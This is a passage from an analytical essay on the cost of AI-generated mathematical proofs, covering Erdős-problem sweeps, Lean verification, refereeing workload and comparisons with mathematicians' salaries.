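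A third stage could spend $2,000 on each of the ten most promising problems that the earlier stages failed to solve, for a total of $20,000. If it solved at least two, it would cost less per solution than the flat sweep.

An even cheaper first step is to search the literature, which can avoid spending $300 to prove something that has already been published. Sawhney and Sellke's section describes ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions that the catalog hadn't recorded.

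### Why a new model justifies a fresh pass

An agent that has failed on a problem several times will probably fail on its next attempt, but those failures are much weaker evidence that a better model would fail. AlphaProof Nexus solved 44 of the 492 integer sequence conjectures, and Claude Opus 4.8 later solved 147 of them.

Suppose, in the example, that a new model can solve 5 percent of the 634 problems left after the first pass, again with a 50 percent chance per attempt. A pass with the new model would find 16 solutions at $12,000 each, while a second pass with the current model would find eight at $23,400 each. So it is usually better to save the money for the next model than to rerun the current one on problems it failed to solve.

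The same reasoning can justify delaying the first sweep. On competition problems, the cost per solution fell about eightfold in ten months. If open problems followed the same trend, the $195,000 sweep would cost about $24,000 ten months later. But there isn't enough evidence to know whether they do, and a mathematician who needs a particular result now may not want to wait.

### Aletheia's sweep of 700 Erdős problems

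Before AlphaProof Nexus, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's catalog listed as open. They ran it in December 2025 and published the results early in 2026. Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). It didn't need formal statements, so it could try about twice as many problems as AlphaProof Nexus.

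The team graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 13 (6.5 percent) meaningfully correct. A valid proof can still fail this test, for example by answering a trivial reading of the question.

*From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that only five of the 13 problems had solutions that seemed to be new; the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Liu counts four autonomous solutions, not five. Jiang and colleagues caution against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because it mixes new proofs with old ones and the 700 included problems that weren't really open. Five new solutions would be 0.7 percent of the problems tried.

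### OpenAI's sweep of 4,000 problems

The 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a search in which its internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9.3 percent. The company's August announcement of ten results did not include the number of problems attempted.

OpenAI appears to have put little work into each problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000.

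If each of the 4,000 attempts used as much computing as the average result, the sweep would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. The cost per full solution, of which there are about 234, would be $1,700 to $17,100.

The true cost could be higher still. OpenAI's three-hour figure covers successful attempts, and failed ones usually take longer. Some of the best results also needed more than the standard procedure. One is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was the strongest result toward the Riemann hypothesis at the time, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more than three hours of computing.

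OpenAI's system worked on different problems from DeepMind's and didn't need to produce a Lean proof for a result to count, so its higher solve rate doesn't mean it was four times as good.

### The cost of sorting the answers

When a sweep produces proofs in ordinary prose, someone has to check which are correct. Feng and colleagues graded 200 candidates to find 13 that were meaningfully correct, which is about 15 candidates per success and 40 per new solution. If each took an expert two hours to grade, an invented figure, the total would be 400 hours, or 80 per new solution. The computing cost doesn't include this time.

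The Lean proof checker accepted no proof for the 344 problems that AlphaProof Nexus failed to solve, so nobody had to read its attempts at them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts review only the statements that the agent had solved, to confirm that each matched the original question. The number of results that people have to examine therefore grows with the number of successes, not the number of problems attempted.

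Writing the proof in Lean also uses tokens, which offsets part of the saving. Searching a collection for proofs in prose makes sense if experts have time to check the proofs or if the problems are hard to state in Lean.

AI can also do some of the sorting of proofs written in prose. Liu helped develop OSVerify, a system in which one agent looks for errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. In 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes that the company's own model had missed. This kind of screening is much cheaper than a human referee, but it can miss errors, so a proof that passes may still be wrong.

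OpenAI's release combined the two approaches. About 156 of the results, or 42 percent, came with complete Lean proofs. Someone still had to check the other 216 or so. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

### Choosing targets

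DeepMind's work on integer sequences, where Gemini narrowed 2,649 open conjectures to 500, shows how to choose targets before spending much on them.

A filter like this costs little. If Gemini 3.1 Pro read 2,000 tokens about each conjecture and wrote 1,000 in reply, judging all 2,649 would cost about $42. Attempting the 2,149 conjectures that Gemini left out, at up to $50 each, would cost up to $107,450.

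The main drawback of filtering is that it discards conjectures the agent could have solved. Nobody knows how many, because DeepMind's team didn't run the agent on the rejected ones. The team could have estimated the number by running it on a random sample of 100. With a $50 cap per conjecture, that would have cost at most $5,000, not counting the work of writing the formal statements.

Gemini wrote those statements for the conjectures it kept, so the team also required the agent to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence before trying to prove a conjecture. This cheap check catches many bad definitions before the expensive part of the search begins. It can't catch a mistake in the conjecture itself, so people still reviewed the results before counting 44 of them as proved.

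Gemini's instructions also excluded famous problems. That was sensible for a system of early 2026, but the same rule would now exclude important problems that AI might be able to solve. OpenAI's October release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, according to Leech and colleagues. Because solutions vary so much in value, a filter should consider a problem's importance as well as the chance of solving it.

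Experts can be good at choosing targets too. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the full agent on four open questions in algebraic geometry, and it solved two, one of which had been well known for about 15 years. That 50 percent is far higher than 2.5 percent, but four problems are too few to establish a solve rate.

Computers can also generate new problems. The agent proved a conjecture about graphs that a program called Graffiti had generated in 1996. Programs like this could extend a collection almost without limit, and the cost per proof might be low, but it is unclear whether anyone would want the proofs.

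### What a sweep can't reach

A search using Lean can only include problems that someone has stated in Lean, so DeepMind's search left out most of Bloom's catalog. AI can write the missing statements, but mistakes are common even when people do the work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team wrote and reviewed 50 statements by hand, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11. Formal Conjectures, the collection DeepMind used, had merged 511 corrections to Lean statements that misstated the problem by October 2026.

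If 22 percent of the 650 statements had such errors, as in the *Annals* set before the audits, the sweep would spend about $43,000 of its $195,000 budget on the wrong problems. The real share is probably lower, because Erdős problems are usually simpler to state than theorems in the *Annals*. An AI audit of every statement before the sweep would still be a good investment.

Lean's library of existing mathematics is another limit. DeepMind's successes were concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where the library is well developed. In other areas, an agent may have to build the background theory before starting on the problem.

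Writing a proof in Lean can be a lot of work even when the proof is already known. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. For two papers on Erdős problems, the system had to prove 258 lemmas and theorems to establish seven main results. A commercial system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

This barrier is falling, however. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. The systems had published proofs to follow, which they wouldn't have for an open problem, but the results show that Lean can now be used well beyond elementary combinatorics.

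In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues had written in May that problems requiring extensive new theory were even further out of reach than most Erdős problems, which is no longer true of AI in general. But a sweep with a $300 cap couldn't have found Alpöge's proof. Writing out its lines just once would cost about $4,250, assuming ten tokens a line and Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens.

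A sweep is also limited to questions that someone has already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the crucial lemmas in his work than to prove them, and none of those lemmas would be in a catalog of open problems.

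## What work is left for people once a proof is found?

The price of a few hundred dollars doesn't cover the work left for people after a proof is found. When Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to check its logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, find out whether the answer is new, and explain the argument so that other mathematicians can use it. If a proof exists only in ordinary prose, experts also have to check the reasoning. In one test, that took two or three referees for every AI-written answer.

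### Checking the statement

When DeepMind's experts checked the solved statements, the word "density" caused difficulty on #125 and #741 (i).

The literal reading, called natural density, is the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to n as n grows, but some sets have no such limit. One example contains 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127, and so on. Its share keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, which are its lower and upper densities.

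The first proof that Tsoukalas and colleagues obtained for #125 concerned natural density and left the main question open. The sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4 could fail to have a positive natural density merely because their share of the integers never approaches a limit, even if it always stays above a third. Only the second proof, for lower density, ruled that out.

Correcting the definition in #741 (i) reversed the answer. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but anyone who relied on the first would have announced the wrong answer to the question Erdős probably meant.

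Sometimes people have to check with whoever posed a problem that the proof answers the intended question. Problem 57 on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained in a message that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample, so the team wrote a new Lean statement that the counterexample worked, and the agent proved it in another search.

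A formal statement can also be false because it lacks a hypothesis. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Without "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, and Lean will accept the disproof. Moalla and colleagues found several errors in Formal Conjectures when their agent, h1, produced suspiciously short disproofs. One was of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which spaces are spheres. Its formal version was missing a hypothesis. Contributors have since corrected most of these statements.

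A short disproof of a famous conjecture almost always means that the file contains an error, so such errors are fairly easy to notice. An error that makes an obscure problem slightly too easy is harder to notice, because the resulting proof looks like an ordinary success.

AI can do part of the checking. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that translates research papers into Lean. One of its agents translates each formal statement back into English without seeing the original, and the system compares the result with the original. Theo also tries to prove well-known facts about every new definition. If it can't, the definition may be wrong. But no program can guarantee that a Lean statement matches a sentence in English, so the team still had human experts review the results.

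The amount of work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. OpenAI's October proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is 199 pages long, but according to Leech and colleagues, its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition of the function already in Lean's library. A number theorist could check the statement quickly. A theorem in a field that Lean's library doesn't cover would take longer, because someone would have to check each new definition too.

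### Checking whether the result is new

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had actually found solutions already in the literature. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and it has since been deleted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

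Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but it isn't the same as solving open problems. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was already known. OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it published comments from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside its announcement that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

A small change to the 1970 construction settles two parts of #12, but that change wasn't in the paper, so searching for the answers would have found nothing. A literature search wouldn't necessarily have revealed how close the problem was to a solution either, because someone had to understand the construction well enough to see what else it could be used for. The agent's proofs are still valid, but the problem now looks easier than its 56 years on the open list suggested.

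Even when the result is new, someone should work out where its ideas came from. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's October release. In it, Roman Sauer writes that two of the solutions use a favorite trick of Sauer's, along with two recent papers based on it. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer was stunned to see it work on two problems that seemed to have nothing in common. Tracing an idea this way credits its inventors and helps other mathematicians see that the technique may be worth trying elsewhere.

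### Explaining the proof

A Lean proof spells out every step, so the main idea is hard to learn from it. Six members of DeepMind's team rewrote the agent's proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, working partly from drafts the agent had generated.

Adamczewski and Bloom write that the five proofs from FrontierMath Erdős, though certainly correct, have not yet been properly "digested". Bloom has written informal explanations of them for the Erdős problems website, as placeholders until experts write full papers.

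Two of the proofs show what this work can add:

- **#1, sets whose selections all have different sums.** The AI's proof uses a sequence of matrices, or tables of numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom found that it was more natural to think of the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The proof also doesn't say how large a set you need to beat a given bound. Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could supply that information.
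- **#74, coloring networks.** The theorem that Lean checked says only that three colors are enough if the number of deleted links grows slowly enough. The argument appears to give a specific rate, roughly log n divided by log log n for a piece with n points. Ignoring constants, that allows about five deletions in a piece with a million points.

In both cases, a person reading the proof learned something that wasn't in the theorem and wasn't part of the task given to Lean or the agent.

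Language models can write a first draft of an explanation. Zhang and colleagues, who built the LeanMarathon system for translating papers into Lean, suggest that a model could also adapt the explanation to the reader. Because a Lean proof contains every detail, the model could turn it into a short overview, an outline for students or a complete derivation.

A readable paper doesn't help much until somebody has read and understood it. Mathematicians normally expect a paper's author to understand its argument, take responsibility for it, and answer colleagues' questions at talks. There may be nobody to answer those questions if the only author is a model that outsiders can't use.

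### Refereeing

If there is no Lean proof, experts have to judge whether the argument is correct. OpenAI published its attempts at the first set of First Proof problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The second round of First Proof gives some idea of how much work this takes. Thirty experts reviewed its 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The referees didn't know which AI system had written each answer. Like journal referees, they judged novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

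That makes between 78 and 117 referee reports, or an average of 11 to 17 for each of the seven problems, out of ten, that received at least one passing answer. If each report took five hours, an invented figure, the refereeing took 390 to 585 hours, or 56 to 84 hours for each of the seven problems. The computing cost only tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The referees' job was also easier than checking a 200-page proof on a poorly understood question, because these problems already had short proofs. Organizers who want to test another AI system in the same way have to find referees again.

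### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training the model behind its October release. By 21 September, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company released 722 papers on 372 problems on 6 October.

The table shows how much refereeing this would need at First Proof's rate. The middle row counts only the results that came without a complete Lean proof, each as one submission even if it has several papers. The hours are again calculated at five per report.

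| What experts would review | Referee reports | Referees, at the same workload | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof: 39 submissions | 78–117 | 30 | 390–585 |
| OpenAI: 216 results without a Lean proof | 432–648 | about 170 | 2,160–3,240 |
| OpenAI: all 722 papers | 1,444–2,166 | about 560 | 7,220–10,830 |

Mathematics has enough people for this work in principle, but not in every specialty. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, saw almost all the major open problems in group theory in that section of the release. Henry Wilton names three solved problems of personal interest and says there are at least ten others. The referees in First Proof each handled about three or four submissions.

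Some of the papers also depend on each other. One addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, so an expert who approved all 62 pages still couldn't have said the problem was solved.

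Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that the zeta function result in OpenAI's release would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but wrote that the papers would take a while to digest, and that the goal must always be human understanding.

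Wilton was much more critical. After a quick look, Wilton found the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. The papers name no authors, and OpenAI didn't submit them to journals, which would have organized the refereeing. Wilton also complained that the company hadn't disclosed how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The complaint about failures is only partly fair, since OpenAI did say the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

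OpenAI had taken advice before the release. In September, it approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Another member, Martin Hairer, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the group is unpaid and free to say what it likes in public.

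The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the release, and OpenAI said it had drawn on them. The table compares what OpenAI did with the main recommendations for proofs that nobody yet understands.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
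|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas, even if the model rediscovered them | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof as a clear, conventional paper | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
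| State the time and cost of each result | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
| Write Lean proofs as far as possible | Included complete Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the results and promised more |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

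OpenAI followed some of the advice on disclosure but postponed much of the work of making the papers easier to read, leaving it to the mathematicians who wanted to understand them. AGMAI had specifically asked AI companies not to leave this work to others, because language models can already greatly improve a rough draft.

AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI replied in its announcement that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics, and that it was working to release the model in question.

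### The cost of putting a written proof into Lean

Translating a proof into Lean can replace the part of refereeing that checks correctness. LeanMarathon did this for two papers on Erdős problems in three runs, which cost between $189 and $624 each. The total was about $1,000 to $1,440, or $140 to $210 for each of the seven main theorems. Finding a new proof of one of DeepMind's Erdős statements with h1 cost a similar amount.

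At $210 each, Lean proofs of OpenAI's remaining 216 results would cost about $45,000. The true cost would probably be much higher, because many of these results rely on theory that nobody has yet written in Lean, whereas LeanMarathon's papers were in areas that Lean's library covers well.

Theo avoids some of that cost by treating theorems from earlier papers as assumptions. Human referees don't usually recheck every cited result either. But someone then has to confirm that each assumption states the published theorem correctly. In two of the seven papers that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues translated, Theo proved everything without such assumptions.

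Theo also found a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. So a Lean translation can be more reliable than ordinary refereeing, as well as saving referees' time.

People still have to check the statement, and should ideally do so before the proof search starts. If the main theorem is misformalized, the money spent on proving it is wasted. LeanMarathon therefore has one agent compare every target statement with the paper's claim before the other agents start on the proofs. This agent can report problems but can't edit the file, so it can't remove a mismatch by changing the statement.

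### Lean as a filter

Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that formal checking can be used to decide which proofs deserve human review. This is clearly right for separating valid proofs from invalid ones, because it spares experts from reading hundreds of wrong answers. Even unfinished Lean files saved time for the mathematicians who worked with DeepMind, because they could focus on the gaps and trust the rest.

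The argument is weaker if "deserve" means more than "are correct". Lean will accept a proof that a sequence equals itself, and it doesn't assess whether a result is important or its method new. If used strictly, the filter would also hold back good prose proofs that are hard to translate into Lean, including any correct ones among OpenAI's 216 results without complete Lean proofs.

A check for correctness also rules out a smaller share of results as AI improves. DeepMind's experts could examine all nine Erdős statements that passed the check. OpenAI's release contained about 156 results with complete Lean proofs, and somebody has to decide which to study first. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, use Tao's term "proof abundance" for this situation, and expect explaining results and exploring their consequences to become more central to mathematics.

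Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of formal mathematics. It also calls for publication formats that give more room to exposition.

Choosing what to read is difficult partly because a result's importance can change quickly. The zeta function result was one of the most celebrated in OpenAI's release, and it had a Lean proof with a short, clear statement. In November, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded its main conclusion. People would now read its 199 pages for the method or for what they prove about related functions.

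## How does the price compare with the cost of a mathematician's work?

Tsoukalas and colleagues write that they don't intend their dollar figures as a comparison between AI and human labor. Any such comparison depends mostly on which failures it includes. If a mathematician needs four and a half months to solve a problem, the work costs roughly $50,000. That is about 170 times the $300 for a successful AlphaProof Nexus run, but only 1.3 times $38,500, a rough estimate of DeepMind's cost per solution including failed searches.

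### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the person and the machine to do the same job. A mathematician who solves a problem normally also writes a readable paper about it, while the agent's $300 pays for a Lean file that somebody still has to explain. The comparison also has to count failures for both or for neither. Finally, the two figures should either both cover only the extra cost of one more attempt or both include a share of earlier costs, such as the model's training and the mathematician's education.

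The answer may also change with the budget. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes as the budget at which AI and human work cost the same. The AI is the better deal only below that budget. In METR's earlier tests, agents were often faster than people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as tasks got harder and budgets grew. To find the horizon for Erdős problems, you would have to pay mathematicians to work through the same list on fixed budgets, which none of the tests described so far did.

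### Binder's estimates

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, tried to estimate both sides of this comparison. Binder (2026) assumes that a mathematician needs at least as much work to solve a well-known open problem as to produce one paper, or about 0.37 years of full-time research. This is a rough lower bound. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's last theorem, and Grigori Perelman spent about as long on the Poincaré conjecture, but someone with the right idea can find a counterexample quickly.

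Estimates based on papers can also be too high. *How hard have we looked?* (Green, 2026) used publications to estimate how many years researchers had spent trying to break various kinds of encryption. The study, which AI models carried out under Matthew Green's supervision, warns that such estimates may substantially overstate the time people spent. Academics also teach and sit on committees, so a year in which they publish three papers isn't a year of full-time research.

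For the AI side, Binder estimated how many arithmetic operations the computers performed, then converted them to dollars.

| Work | Problems with data | Mean operations | Range | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^18 to 8.0 × 10^19 | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^18 to 2.0 × 10^21 | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes (outlier) | 1 | 6.5 × 10^23 | – | $2.7 million |

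The dollar figures work out to about $4 per 10^18 operations. At that rate, the nine solutions cost about $7 to $330 each, and the Lean proofs cost $10 to $8,200.

Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how much computing they used and only sometimes release figures that let others infer it. For example, the estimate by Leech and colleagues for OpenAI's October results spans a 20-fold range of tokens, and converting tokens to operations also requires guessing the model's size. The nine problems also aren't a random sample, since they are the ones for which some information was available.

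The Navier–Stokes proof took about 24,000 times as much computing as the average for the nine. Including it as a tenth problem would raise the mean cost of a solution from $110 to about $270,000. It makes sense to exclude it when estimating the cost of a typical solution, but anyone working on the most famous problems can expect a few to cost far more.

### Famous problems solved since May

Binder also measured how much AI has achieved, using the 300 open problems that mathematicians write about most. The problems are ranked by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts listed in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature.

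| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96-fold |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39-fold |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57-fold |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47-fold |

The 32 solutions in the top 100 are more than mathematicians found from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the record for a full year was four. Across the top 300, the total since May is 95, which would have taken more than 25 years at the old rate of about 1 percent a year. In Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), Binder attributes 88 of the 95 to AI systems or people working with them, and seven to people alone.

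Some of the proofs may be flawed, though Binder points out that losing several would hardly change the conclusion. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results from the previous decade, so AI's success was not limited to conjectures that a counterexample could refute.

Mathematicians have been writing papers about these problems for years, which isn't true of many of the Erdős problems. Solving one of them at a low price is therefore more impressive than solving an obscure question at the same price.

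### Putting a salary on it

To turn 0.37 years into dollars, we assume a mathematician earns a round $100,000 a year. The results below scale with salary, so a salary of $50,000 would halve them. Employers also pay for costs such as taxes, pensions, office space and management. Hepburn, in *The Price of Thinking*, puts the full cost of an employee at 30 to 40 percent above the salary. That is a rule of thumb for jobs in general, and a university's overheads may be higher.

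At 35 percent, the mathematician costs $135,000 a year, or $67.50 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. So:

cost of a human solution = 0.37 × $135,000 ≈ $50,000

The table divides $50,000 by what various AI solutions cost. A ratio of 10 means that the mathematician costs ten times as much.

| AI solutions | Cost per successful run | Ratio | Cost per solution, failures included | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
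| Binder's nine problems | $110 | 450 | unknown | – |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | $300 | 170 | $38,500 (illustrative) | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard Erdős conjectures, benchmark run | $233 | 210 | $10,100 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same conjectures, all attempts | $326 | 150 | over $44,000 | about 1 |
| OpenAI's October results | $100–$1,000 | 50–500 | $1,100–$10,800 | 5–45 |

Counting the AI's failures reduces its cost advantage by a factor of about 130 for DeepMind's search, about 43 for Astra's benchmark run, at least 135 for all of Astra's attempts, and about 11 for OpenAI's October results. For DeepMind's search, the uncertainty about what a failure cost matters just as much. The estimates in the earlier section range from $11,800 per solution, at which the mathematician costs about four times as much as the agent, to $312,000, at which the agent costs six times as much as the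 mathematician.

The table leaves out OpenAI's ten results from August because nobody outside the company knows how many problems it tried. Understanding AI, a newsletter, guesses that Astra solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the problems it tried. If every attempt cost $200, each solution would have cost at least $4,000 to $20,000, and the ratio would be no more than about 3 to 13.

Including the cost of a Lean proof changes the comparison less than counting failures does. At Binder's averages, finding a solution and writing it in Lean together cost $1,050, which lowers the first ratio from 450 to about 48.

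Even the $2.7 million for Navier–Stokes isn't obviously a bad deal. It would pay for 20 years of a mathematician's work. At the same rate, the seven years Wiles spent on Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost about $945,000. But that figure is for a successful attempt, and many people have spent years on Navier–Stokes without solving it.

All these ratios will soon be out of date. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the price of solving open problems fell at that rate, DeepMind's $38,500 would become about $3,000 in a year, and the ratio would rise from 1.3 to 17. However, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the cost of an AI system's best performance can grow at the same time, because newer agents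 take on longer tasks. If that cost rises faster than the length of the tasks, the most advanced systems become less competitive with people.

### Counting people's failures too

The "failures included" ratios are unfair to AI because they include the cost of every failed AI attempt but only the four and a half months of human work that succeeded. Most people who work on a famous problem never solve it, and their universities still pay them.

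The comparison can be roughly corrected using Binder's historical figures, which show that mathematicians solved 177 of the most-studied problems in the 51 years from 1975 to 2025. If each of the 300 problems had, on average, the equivalent of one full-time mathematician working on it throughout, that would be 15,300 years of research, or 86 years and $11.7 million per solution. The assumption of one mathematician per problem is invented, and probably too low for the most famous problems. OpenAI's October results cost at most about $10,800 each, including failures, so the corrected ratio is about 1,000 instead of 5.

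The two lists of problems differ, so 1,000 is not a measurement. But counting failures on only one side can distort the ratio by a factor of hundreds.

The same correction is smaller for Erdős problems, because people have put much less work into many of them. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems in Bloom's catalog went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had rediscovered or checked an old solution. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the catalog when he noticed #339, because it seemed too straightforward to be open. How long a problem has been open is therefore a poor guide to how many hours people have spent on it.

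0.37 years may also be far too long for the easier Erdős statements. The proof for #138 is one paragraph, and a specialist could perhaps have found it in a week, which would cost about $2,700. That is nine times the price of a $300 run but a fourteenth of $38,500.

Paying specialists to spend a week on each of DeepMind's 353 statements would cost about $950,000. If they solved nine, each solution would cost $106,000 with failures included, nearly three times the agent's $38,500. But real specialists would skip the statements that looked hopeless and might spend months on a promising one, so they could do considerably better, or solve a different nine.

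### What else the salary pays for

During those 86 years per famous solution, mathematicians were also paid to prove partial results, invent techniques, teach students and solve other problems that weren't on any list. Counting all of that time toward the 177 solutions therefore overstates their cost.

The theory around a theorem can be worth more than its proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a result he considers the second best of his career. Once he had the right definitions and background, the proof took only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. An agent given the finished statement might have proved it for a few dollars, but most of the work was developing the definitions and background needed to state it.

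The price of a proof leaves out what people learn from research, including research that fails. A doctoral student who spends a year on a problem without solving it may use what they learned for decades. The price also leaves out mathematicians' understanding, judgment, ability to communicate and care for a shared mathematical culture. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that mathematicians will remain valuable for these reasons.

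Not every human proof has all these benefits, though. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, doubts that the profession is set up to produce as much understanding as possible, and blames a mismatch between the values mathematicians profess and the incentives they have created. If a mathematician spends four months on a paper that nobody reads, an AI proof of the same theorem may be a fairly close substitute.

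### Training costs and the next attempt

The price of an AI proof leaves out most of what made the proof possible, including the model's training and the centuries of mathematics the model learned from. Leaving out the earlier mathematics doesn't bias the comparison, because human mathematicians also use it without paying for it.

Training costs are harder to account for, because the result depends on how much of them you assign to mathematics. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and you assign 1 percent of that to mathematics. Divided among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, this adds about $27,000 per problem, more than the whole estimated cost of the search. If the model later solves 10,000 more, the training cost per problem falls to about $1,000. All of these numbers except the 372 are invented.

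Binder deliberately leaves out the cost of training. Companies spend billions of dollars on training because the models are useful for programming and other paid work, and their mathematical ability is largely a side effect. On this view, the right figure is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of the extra computing needed to solve the problem.

The right measure for deciding whether to run one more attempt is the cost of that attempt, because the money for training and earlier failures is already spent. The same reasoning applies to mathematicians' time. Their education is also in the past, so the value of their next few hours depends on what else they could do with them.

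At $67.50 an hour, a $300 attempt costs about as much as four and a half hours of a mathematician's time. The attempt will often be more likely to help than those hours would, especially if the mathematician has already spent weeks on the problem and is stuck. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Daniel Litt said he expected AI to have a significant impact by making it very cheap to try things.

The marginal cost also includes the mathematician's time. If writing the formal statement takes two hours and checking it takes one, those three hours raise the cost of a $300 attempt to about $500.

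A funder can't use marginal cost to decide whether to pay for a whole search, because the budget must also cover the attempts that will fail. Marginal cost also can't show whether it would be worthwhile for a company to train a model for mathematics alone.

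## What could cheap proofs change in how mathematics is done and funded?

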